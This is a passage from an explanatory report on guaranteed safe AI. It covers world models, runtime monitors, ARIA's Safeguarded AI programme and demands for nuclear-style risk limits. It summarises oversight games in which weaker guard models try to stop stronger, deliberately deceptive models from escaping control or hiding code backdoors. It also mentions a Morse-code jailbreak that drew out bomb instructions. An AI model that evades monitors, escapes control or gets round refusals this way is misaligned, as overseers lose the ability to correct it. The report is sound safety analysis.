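Monitoring is meant to catch errors the designers did not foresee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing observations with the world model's predictions while the system runs, and disabling the AI if the two do not match. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that also measure the error in their models and correct it as they learn.

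Monitoring works if sensors detect an error before it causes harm. Suppose again that the chance of an omission is 1 percent. If an omission has a 90 percent chance of causing a visible mismatch within a year, a year without a mismatch lowers the chance of an omission to about 0.1 percent. If the mismatch appears only in an event that happens once in 1,000 years, the same year lowers it to 0.999 percent. Monitoring may not work for the DNA machine, because the first visible sign of an omission might be an outbreak.

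Nuclear plants have sensors that trigger an automatic shutdown. Operators can also look for evidence against their assumptions over the years, but someone has to act on that evidence. TEPCO's core damage estimates still left out floods long after the 1991 leak at Unit 1.

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. Turning off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues add a backup system that brings the car to a safe state. The backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a similar design, in which the guarantee applies to the main controller, monitor and backup controller working together. The main controller then needs less scrutiny, because the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over safely after the main controller's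 next few actions.

This arrangement assumes that a safe state exists, that the backup can reach it in time, and that whatever caused the main controller to fail has not also disabled the backup. Even after shutdown, a reactor stays safe only while it is cooled. At Fukushima Daiichi, diesel generators were the backup for grid power, and only one of them, at Unit 6, kept running after the flood.

In the worked example with *h* at 1 in 100, a monitor and backup that prevented nine accidents out of ten would cut the total from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, a far larger reduction than any improvement in the proof could achieve. But the backup has to work when the world model is wrong, so a proof in the same model cannot show that the backup is reliable.

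### The dispute over guarantees in an open world

Critics argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any world model of a physical setting is a rough approximation. In their view, the threats that matter most are also the hardest to model. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was near the limit of what researchers could do. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating trillions of far more complicated cells for years, using data about that person's body that nobody can collect.

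Defenders of the framework reply that a safe model must be accurate but need not be precise. They say that checking every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells may be enough to rule out infection. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because this test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but the model must still include every route into a cell. A DNA sequence can do harm without being a virus, for example if someone inserts it into human cells with a gene-editing tool. Modelers can add each new route, but the proof does not show whether the list is complete.

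A safer version of the DNA machine would avoid the need to model most of the biology. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. The world model would then mainly describe the machine and possible tampering. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, but it would do so openly and outside the proof.

The broader objection is that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where new kinds of objects and behaviour keep appearing. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the view that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive systems in unpredictable environments. For example, a self-driving car can respond cautiously to a new hazard only if it recognises the hazard as unfamiliar. Its detector relies on features learned from past examples, and the hazard may look ordinary on those features. Some defenders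 of guaranteed safe AI accept the general objection but aim for proofs under stated assumptions, and would measure progress by how many assumptions they can remove.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three replies. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This works for known doubts, such as disagreement over the size of an earthquake, but less well for an effect that nobody has considered.

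"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while a safety proof has to cover all the relevant ones. A dangerous AI system could therefore exist well before a world model accurate enough for such a proof.

They also reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and outside experts can then challenge the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if no sufficiently accurate model is possible, there is presumably no way to ensure safety. That may be true, but people can reduce a danger without modelling it well, for example by putting a generator in a watertight room, which helps even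 against a wave that nobody predicted.

The two sides also disagree about which AI systems the framework is for. Defenders say it suits fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and do not expect it to produce a safe chatbot. Critics find this inconsistent with the argument that the framework is important, which concerns powerful AI systems in open-ended settings. The early papers partly support the critics. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even social systems can be modelled precisely, and Dalrymple and colleagues included household robots and plans to stabilise the climate among their examples. By 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, David Dalrymple estimated that tasks making up 5 to 12 percent of GDP could eventually have provably safe solutions.

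Critics also object that even with a perfect proof about a DNA machine, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. Defenders propose cryptographic identification and hardware that reveals tampering, while critics expect that regular physical inspections will be needed. Ammann, who runs a British government-funded programme on such proofs, lists this identification problem among the programme's open problems.

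Defenders of guaranteed safe AI are right that useful limits on harm do not require a perfect simulation, and that a monitor makes sense alongside a proof because the proof's conditions may fail. But the word "guaranteed" overstates what a conditional proof can provide, as critics argue. The defenders' case is strongest for machines with few functions in controlled surroundings, where engineers have a realistic chance of listing everything that matters.

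### What better AI provers change

AI systems now produce major computer-checked proofs, including solutions to famous open problems in mathematics. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro still listed fully automatic verification as a challenge for others to solve. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems' success rate at proving that existing programs met their specifications had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When the systems had to write both the program and the proof, they succeeded in 82 percent of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. AI provers have improved considerably since then.

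This removes much of the doubt about whether anyone could produce enough proofs, but a mathematical problem comes with its axioms fixed. A proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from those axioms, so it cannot detect an effect that a world model has left out. In the worked example, a perfect prover would improve only the smaller term. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as proving scales up, and people will have to audit these carefully.

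Proofs that take less effort can still help indirectly. Engineers could check a controller against hundreds of world models instead of one, or repeat the verification whenever new data arrived. They could also use more cautious models, whose proofs tend to be harder. If these steps lowered the chance of a relevant omission from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the total risk in the example would fall almost tenfold.

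Defenders also want AI systems to help with the modelling itself by drafting world models for human experts, searching the scientific literature for missing effects and suggesting situations in which a model gives an absurd answer. This could reveal effects that the experts had overlooked, especially if they are already described in print, as the evidence for the Jogan tsunami was. It is less promising for effects that nobody has recorded.

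## Building world models in practice

The main attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper that named the approach, and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple planned to demonstrate AI systems that manage real equipment under quantitative guarantees, but ARIA has since shifted the focus of the programme's new applications to cybersecurity.

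### Languages and certificates

ARIA's list of funded projects includes 22 theory projects to develop languages for world models, safety specifications and proofs. Such a language has to describe discrete switches, continuous temperatures, random events and neural networks, because one real system may combine all four. It also has to express uncertainty as a probability where engineers have good data, and as a range of possibilities where that may be all they can give.

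It may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid is safe, because the grid has too many possible states. Researchers therefore use AI to search for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A small trusted program then checks them.

Suppose a container of medicine must stay between 2 and 8°C, and its controller aims for 5°C. In the world model, the controller halves any deviation from 5°C each hour, and the weather then shifts the temperature by at most 1 degree. If the deviation is at most 2 degrees now, an hour later it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees. A container that starts between 3 and 7°C therefore stays there indefinitely. The range from 3 to 7°C is the certificate, and anyone can check it with one line of arithmetic, however the controller was designed.

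If the weather can add 2 degrees rather than 1, the largest deviation grows from 2 to 3, then to 3.5, and approaches 4. The medicine can then get too warm within two hours. The certificate is still correct for the model, but only measurements of real containers can show whether the weather can add 1 degree or 2.

### What ARIA changed, and why

| | Plan in 2024 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models and proofs | Wider scope and more money |
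| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop specialised AI | Cancelled |
| Applications | AI in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecoms | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
| Intended effect | Agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that requires proofs | Better protection of software and infrastructure |

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme needed, and ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. The £18 million went to the tools instead. The progress of AI provers since then supports his decision.

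ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems. The original aim was to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper, which would be much safer than a general chat service. This assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress in AI has disproved, according to ARIA's programme page. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

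The programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires. There is good reason to expect results, because in an earlier US military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter.

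These reasons concern urgency, and ARIA has not concluded that world models of physical systems are unworkable. But the change means the programme will produce less evidence on whether they work. A firewall's world model has to describe data packets and processors, but it can leave out weather, medicine and most human behaviour. Evidence about harder settings will have to come mainly from the earlier application projects, which ARIA is allowing to finish.

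### Keeping medicines cold

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for the first phase of applications, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The money was for about ten teams, and nine were working by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team's project, with the drug company AstraZeneca, runs until November 2027, according to the University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3*.

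The startup HASH leads another project, on supply chains for medicines. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* draws on interviews with more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies and describes six possible uses of AI. One is to keep medicines cold in transit. Many vaccines and other drugs must stay between 2 and 8°C, but today a sensor typically reports a breach only after it has happened, and staff then have to decide whether the batch is still usable. HASH cites an estimate that cold-chain losses of vaccines cost €4 billion a year in Europe alone. An AI system would predict a breach and prevent it, for example by rerouting the shipment or holding it in cold storage.

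The planned world model has four parts:

- past and forecast conditions at each stage of the journey
- the available interventions, with their expected travel times and temperatures
- how well the product tolerates heat and cold, and how it degrades
- replacement stock, in case a batch is lost

HASH builds such models as Petri nets, which its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, explains in a post for the research lab Ink & Switch. A Petri net consists of places, tokens and transitions. Here the places are a supplier, a vehicle, a warehouse and a quarantine area, and each batch is a token. A transition, such as loading a truck, moves the token from one place to another. HASH uses an extended version in which each token also carries values that change continuously and partly at random, such as the batch's temperature and remaining shelf life. The verifier checks a safety rule by testing whether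 the net can reach a forbidden state, such as a spoiled batch marked as delivered.

HASH states its safety rules in absolute terms. The system must never recommend an action that makes a breach more likely, and never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs assessment. It must detect every breach, and it must not divert stock from a high-priority destination to a lower-priority one. According to Vilkinsons' post, however, the proof would certify these rules only "up to probability ε", so there would still be a chance of up to ε that the system breaks one.

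The model leaves out some important things, and others are hard to include. Its four parts do not account for a faulty or badly placed thermometer, though HASH intends to collect calibration records. If the sensor near the door shows 5°C while vials at the back freeze, a model that relies on the sensor will record no breach. Suppliers may also refuse to share data, and companies often don't write down how their staff handle exceptions. In an interview for ARIA's *HASH* (2026), Vilkinsons said that a process that appears to have ten steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches.

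HASH has been developing prototypes with synthetic data that it generates to resemble real supply chains. Testing on this data helps find programming errors, but it is weak evidence that the model is right, because the same people's understanding of supply chains shapes both the data and the model. HASH accepts that proper validation needs real company data. It plans to let people approve or reject the system's recommendations at first, compare the results with the predictions, and automate decisions only later.

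No guarantee for this application is public yet. HASH planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026, and in June its founders still described real-world use as the goal for the coming year. They have not published a value for ε or a comparison of the model's predictions with temperatures measured on real shipments.

Such a comparison would need a lot of data, since a clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that the system breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 shipments, HASH would need about 30,000 shipments without a violation, and for 1 in a million it would need about 3 million. The shipments would all have to take place under conditions like those in which the system will operate. For a very small ε, engineers would have to test parts of the model separately, for instance by putting a container in a climate chamber, and rely on the model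 to combine the results.

Vilkinsons considers this ability to combine events a major advantage. Past records may not contain a supplier failure, a port closure, an equipment breakdown and a surge in demand in the same week, but a model can represent all four together. The difficulty is estimating the probability of the combination. If each event has a 1 percent chance in a given week and they are independent, the chance of all four is 1 in 100 million. If a pandemic that starts about once in 40 years causes all four, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, or 50,000 times as high. The model therefore has to include the common cause as well as the four events. TEPCO's blackout estimates left out such a common cause.

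### Models that agents learn and revise

Building models from interviews is slow, so some researchers want AI agents to learn world models from experience. It is hard to make the learned model simple enough to verify and to know how far to trust it. Florent Delgrange's February 2026 proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, uses the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not hit workers or other robots.

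The robot learns a simplified model of the warehouse while it learns to make deliveries. A verifier checks the robot's plan against the rule on collisions, using the simplified model. It can then issue a certificate that covers two things, whether the plan obeys the rule in the model and how closely the model matches the warehouse. The gap between model and warehouse is called the abstraction error. Researchers measure it by comparing what the model predicts after each action with what really happens. In simplified form, the result is an average:

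E = Σ w(s, a) × d(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes when the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*, and w(s, a) is the share of the robot's data that comes from that combination. The error therefore covers only combinations that appear in the data.

Suppose 99.9 percent of a robot's data comes from the main corridor, where the model's error is 0.001, and 0.1 percent from a shortcut, where it is 0.9. The average error is about 0.002, which looks excellent. If the robot then finds that the shortcut is faster and always takes it, the average error rises to 0.9, more than 400 times as high. Delgrange describes such a case, in which a model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there.

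His remedy is to estimate the error separately for each part of the warehouse and update it as the robot collects data. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough evidence about it. Another safeguard is to keep every model consistent with the data so far and change the robot's plan only if the new plan is better in all of them. Existing versions of that method need a lot of data and do not work in large environments.

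Local error estimates would be an improvement, but they depend on how the model divides up the world. If forklifts use the main corridor only at night and the model doesn't include the time of day, thousands of daytime trips will make the corridor look thoroughly explored, even at night.

Delgrange also proposes a way to repair a model when conditions change. If a corridor is blocked, a language model writes a new description of the warehouse as a short program. A verifier tests the program and returns any counterexamples, which the language model uses to correct the program. The robot then tries the new plan and collects more data.

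In this scheme the language model may also revise the specification, which is risky. A blocked corridor justifies dropping the instruction to use it, but not relaxing the rule about workers. A verifier that receives only the new specification cannot check whether a change was legitimate, so people would need to fix the safety rules in advance. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and much of it does not yet exist as working software.

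### Accurate predictions and unsafe decisions

In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Xiaoma Wang and colleagues explain that accurate predictions are not enough for safety because prediction is only one step on the way to an action. They divide the process into six stages: collecting observations, estimating the current state, predicting what will happen, choosing a plan, carrying it out and learning from the result. For instance, a robot may lose track of an obstacle behind a shelf and predict a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and a short delay in the brakes leaves too little time to stop. An accuracy score for the prediction stage alone would not cover the lost obstacle or the brake delay.

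Accuracy on familiar data also says little about unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a refrigerated container's cooling unit can cope with outside temperatures of up to 30°C. Above that, the inside warms by half a degree for every extra degree outside. A model trained only on shipments at 10 to 30°C learns that the inside is always at 5°C:

| Outside temperature | Actual inside temperature | Predicted inside temperature | Error |
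|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 5.1°C | 5.0°C | 0.1°C |
| 30°C | 5.1°C | 5.0°C | 0.1°C |
| 36°C | 8.1°C | 5.0°C | 3.1°C |
| 42°C | 11.1°C | 5.0°C | 6.1°C |

The error at 42°C is 61 times the error on the training data, and the medicine is already too warm at 36°C. More shipments at 10 to 30°C would not help, because a model that includes the cooling limit and one that leaves it out make the same predictions in that range. Someone has to test the container in hotter conditions or know how the cooling unit works. A statistical limit on the error is valid for new shipments only if they come from the same range of conditions as the training data.

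A planner that searches for plans that look good in the model can be more likely to act on the model's errors. Suppose the model misjudges 1 route in 1,000 on average, and makes any such route look better than every correctly judged one. A route picked at random has a 0.1 percent chance of being misjudged, but a planner that compares 1,000 routes has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one misjudged route, and will then choose one.

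Wang and colleagues add that a model may keep everything it needs for its task and still lose information that matters for safety. For example, a model trained to predict delivery times does not need to distinguish an empty aisle from one where a worker is standing just out of the way. Using the same model to control a system and to test it is also risky, because the test will have the same errors as the controller.

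The assurance group at the University of York starts from the evidence engineers need to justify a claim that a system is safe. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, asks whether a model can represent the assumptions, uncertainties, causes and operating limits on which such a claim depends. Today's learned models usually don't represent these. A self-driving car, for example, has to detect when visibility drops below the level its designers assumed and determine how this affects its ability to drive safely.

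Zou stresses the difference between correlation and cause. Suppose drivers halve their speed in fog and crash no more often than on clear days. A model trained on their records will correctly predict few crashes in fog. If a planner relies on that prediction and drives through fog at full speed, the prediction will be wrong, because the low crash rate depended on people slowing down. More records of drivers who slow down would not correct the mistake.

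### Known physics and open settings

Engineers have the best chance of building an adequate model where they know the physics and the system does only a few things. Power grids are a good example. *Assured autonomy* (December 2025) notes that grid operators already work within explicit limits: supply must equal demand, and power lines must stay within their heat and voltage limits. It adds that grids already have the alarms and protective equipment that a monitored AI system would need. Engineers can state the conditions in which a physics-based simulator is valid, but a learned simulator's limits depend on its training data and are harder to state.

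Even a power grid can't be modelled with physics alone. Operators must keep it stable under "credible contingencies", and someone has to decide which failures are credible, much as engineers choose a design basis for a nuclear plant. Grids are also becoming harder to predict as millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries connect to them. If a million 7-kilowatt car chargers switch on together, demand rises by 7 gigawatts. The laws of electricity determine how that load affects the power lines, but not whether the chargers will all respond to the same price signal at once.

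An Oxford team in the ARIA programme is working on this problem. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that AI systems trained by trial and error could coordinate such devices, but grid operators don't use them because they lack safety guarantees. The team has published a coordination method that accounts for network limits and uncertainty, but has not reported a safety guarantee.

Models of epidemics or economies must predict a great deal of human behaviour. Ammann suggests that researchers in such fields may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. That goal is realistic, and it would catch contradictions between parts of a large model. But a consistent model can still be wrong about how many people will stay at home during an outbreak.

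Other AI systems are also difficult to model because their developers keep changing them. If HASH needed a year to collect data on 30,000 shipments, and freight companies replaced their AI planners every three months, most of the data would describe planners no longer in use. The container's insulation would probably behave much as before, so tests of that part of the model would remain useful, but the estimates of delays and available cargo space would need new data after each replacement.

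## Calls for AI safety guarantees on the nuclear model

Some prominent AI researchers want developers to prove that their systems will stay under human control, and they cite nuclear power as the precedent. HASH has not yet published a guarantee for a container of medicine, which would be far easier to produce.

### One in a hundred million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has demanded proof that AI companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to "one in a hundred million, in line with nuclear reactor requirements". *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes this demand, which he made in December 2025 when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its latest grades for AI companies. Russell complained that companies admit the risk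 could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and can neither justify nor improve these figures.

According to The New World, Russell wants to require developers to show that a product's risk is below a defined limit before they deploy it. He told NDTV that he also wants governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

His limit is much stricter than the figures that nuclear regulators use:

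| Figure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI, as company heads estimate it, according to Russell | 1 in 10 to 1 in 3 |
| Usual benchmark for core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Lowest estimate among 61 US reactors | about 1 in 250,000 per reactor-year |
| Acceptable meltdown risk in The New World's account of Russell's argument | 1 in a million per year |
| TEPCO's last estimate for Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 | 1 in 26 million per reactor-year |
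| Russell's limit for losing control of AI | 1 in 100 million per year |

The New World compares the last figure to the risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is a better match than a reactor accident. A stricter limit than the one for reactors also makes sense because the possible harm is much greater. If losing control of AI killed all 8 billion people, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million would mean an average of 80.

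The Future of Life Institute asks for quantitative thresholds but does not propose a specific number. Reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that companies rarely give quantitative thresholds for strengthening their safeguards. The institute wants Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk, and OpenAI to adopt measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce and commit to notifying the authorities when a system crosses one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers, including Russell, share its concerns.

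Other proposals start with a ban. By December 2025, more than 120,000 people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until it is controllable and has public support. US Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a ban, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wants companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability of losing control over superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer. The name comes from an apocryphal story about the physicist Arthur Compton. He and his colleagues supposedly put the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere below 3 × 10⁻⁵, and Compton then supported the test of July 1945.

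Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried out one way to calculate such a figure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an AI system that tries to escape control and a weaker one that guards it. They give each player a rating, as in chess, and the ratings determine the guard's chance of winning:

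P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the guard's rating in the game and E_H is the rating of the system that tries to escape. Equal ratings give the guard a 50 percent chance of winning. If the guard is 400 points behind, its chance falls to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games and measured how a model's rating in each game rises with its general ability. They then calculated what would happen if developers used a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, used that one to oversee the next, and so on. Control holds only if every step succeeds, so the researchers multiplied the chances of success. For a final system 400 points above the first guard in general ability, with the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

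| Game | The guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other three games, the guards fail about 90 percent of the time. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark calculated a 90 percent chance that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

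The wargames are weak evidence for any real probability. In them, one language model narrates the crisis and decides whether another has escaped, and Engels and colleagues concede that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They also told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. Multiplying the probabilities for each step assumes that the steps fail independently, but a flaw that one model passes on to the next could make several steps fail at once. TEPCO made a similar assumption about generators in its blackout estimates.

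By the same formula, such games are far from Russell's limit. The guard would need to be 3,200 points ahead of the system it guards for a failure rate of one in 100 million per game. To confirm that rate with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need about 300 million games without an escape, whereas they played 50 wargames for each pair of models.

A Compton constant also covers only one attempt at control, while Russell's limit covers a year. Engels and colleagues connect the two with a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half:

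t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that an attempt fails and τ is the interval between attempts. With one attempt a year, a 10 percent chance of failure gives a half-life of 6.6 years, and a chance of one in 100 million gives 69 million years. With monthly attempts, the chance of failure per attempt must be no more than about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the yearly risk within Russell's limit.

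### A research goal in Singapore

Russell and Tegmark also helped plan a 2025 conference in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists three lines of research under "Guaranteed safety by design": turning what a model has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified parts. A guarantee might cover only some parts of a system, which would leave less for people to control.

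Elsewhere the document compares limits on risk to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But Song and colleagues set no limit or penalty. They also say that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

A second meeting in May 2026 produced a follow-up, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It still describes quantitative methods as neither common nor practical for such systems. Russell and Tegmark were on its steering committee, so they have put their names to this assessment even though they demand quantitative safety guarantees.

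### Why ask for a number that nobody can produce

The demand for nuclear-style guarantees makes more sense as a rule about who has the burden of proof. Today critics have to show that an AI system is dangerous, and they may be unable to do so before it causes harm. If the yearly risk of losing control were 10 percent, there would still be a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without it happening, and companies could present those years as evidence of safety. If developers had to prove safety, a short record without accidents would count for very little.

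This rule would have mattered at Fukushima Daiichi, where TEPCO kept the reactors running while experts reviewed its 2008 tsunami calculation. If TEPCO had been required to show that a flood of the calculated size was sufficiently rare, its doubts about the calculation would have counted against running the reactors.

Requiring a calculation also exposes the assumptions behind a risk estimate. When a company head says the risk is one in ten, nobody can check how they got that figure. Engels and colleagues' calculation may be crude, but readers can see that it assumes the steps are independent and can dispute that assumption.

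A common rule could also help companies that want to be more careful. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies want to stop the race but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous, and that some cited competitors. A limit on every developer would remove that excuse, at least in the countries that enforce it.

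### What reactor regulators add to the number

Nuclear regulators do not rely on a risk figure alone. Engels and colleagues write that the US "requires" a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year, but the NRC treats that figure as a benchmark and weighs it alongside design rules, safety margins, layers of protection and inspections.

Some of these supports are hard to reproduce for AI. Engineers can calculate how far a steel beam is from breaking, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a language model is from misbehaving. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a behavior discovered only after release. If the system refused the same requests in plain English, as developers train such systems to do, then a trivial change defeated the safeguard, which resembles the cliff-edge effect at Fukushima more than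 the gradual weakening of a beam.

Outside review is easier to copy, but it was weak at Fukushima, where the regulator did not see TEPCO's 2008 calculation until March 2011. TEPCO's estimate for Unit 1 left out tsunamis and came within a factor of four of even Russell's limit. A low number from the company that wants to run the plant is therefore poor evidence unless someone else can examine what went into it. A company facing a strict limit can also be tempted to adjust its calculations, as Chubu Electric's staff did at Hamaoka.

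The institute's reviewers describe similar weaknesses at AI companies. Almost none obtain a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI indicated that outside testing of one system finished only after the system had been broadly used inside the company for a period. OpenAI's leadership can also overrule its safety advisory group. The institute asks for independent audits as well as numbers, so its demands are closer to nuclear practice than Russell's figure alone.

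### Arguing that a system is safe

A developer can also make a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. The argument breaks one main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. If it includes probabilities, the developer also has to explain why they apply.

Suppose a company wants to claim that an AI programming assistant cannot send customer data outside the company. It might divide this into two smaller claims, that the assistant runs on a computer without a network connection and that an employee checks every file before it leaves that computer. Inspecting the hardware supports the first claim, and records of the checks support the second. A reviewer might then object that employees approve hundreds of files a day and hardly read them. The company has to answer this objection, change the process or openly accept the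 risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend this approach in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Both specialize in the safety of critical systems such as aircraft controls and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They now worry that people who write these cases tend to look for confirmation. In their version, Assurance 2.0, reviewers attach specific doubts, called "defeaters", to any part of the argument. A case is finished only when its writers have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a remaining risk. The defeaters stay in the file, so later reviewers can see how the writers dealt with them.

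In a safety case, TEPCO's 2008 calculation would have been an obvious defeater for the claim that the sea could not reach the reactor buildings, and the company would have had to answer it in writing. But a company can leave out a doubt that it prefers to keep quiet, so safety cases need outside review as much as risk estimates do.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept numerical estimates, but think a case should establish both how rarely the system fails and how confident the assessors are in that figure. For example, an assessor might conclude with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Russell's limit corresponds to about one failure in 900 billion hours, but includes no required confidence level, although a 5 percent chance that the estimate is badly wrong could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

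### The steps before the proof

Bloomfield and Rushby see three ways for AI assurance to go wrong: it may address the wrong risks, use inadequate methods, or fail to communicate its claims to the public. They compare it with eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems. Guaranteed safe AI explicitly covers only three of them:

| Step | Example for an autopilot | Part of guaranteed safe AI |
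|---|---|---|
| Describe the environment | Weather, aerodynamics, how sensors fail | World model |
| State what the system must do | Hold a given altitude | – |
| Look for hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | – |
| Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Safety specification |
| Check that the requirements cover the hazards | A new fire extinguisher can itself fail | – |
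| Specify how the system works | How the software responds to its sensors | – |
| Verify the system | Code reviews and testing | Verifier |
| Make the overall safety case | The argument for letting the aircraft fly | – |

The missing steps include the ones that fail most often. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the industry uses little formal proof. They trace the failures to requirements that did not cover every hazard. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software's requirements did not address the danger of a fault in a single sensor, so better proofs that the software met those requirements would not have helped.

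This is a fair criticism, though Bloomfield and Rushby allow that the other steps may be implicit. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every relevant effect, and developers cannot meet that requirement without first looking for hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing the nuclear industry's idea of design-basis events. Nobody can analyse every situation an AI system might encounter, so developers would choose justified worst cases meant to cover the rest, such as "the largest credible tsunami" for a reactor. For an AI system, a worst case might be an attacker who has stolen the model and has a month to remove its safeguards. Developers would then have to show that the system, or the people and institutions around it, could withstand such an attack.

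At Fukushima, however, the mistake was in judging which tsunami was credible. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty and add that AI hazards may be too varied for any list to cover. The worst case may also change quickly. The largest earthquake that the Japan Trench can produce does not change from year to year, but the attacker in the example will have better AI tools within months. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also want systems that can recover from events beyond the design basis, including ones that nobody foresaw.

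General-purpose models pose a further problem because a safety case must be made for a particular setting, and developers do not know where people will use their models. A model that is safe for drafting letters may be unsafe in a chemical plant. Bloomfield and Rushby propose working through representative applications in detail, with simple, well-tested guards that check the AI system's actions. They criticise existing company and national plans for relying on weak tests and then adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

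### Missing data and unsettled science

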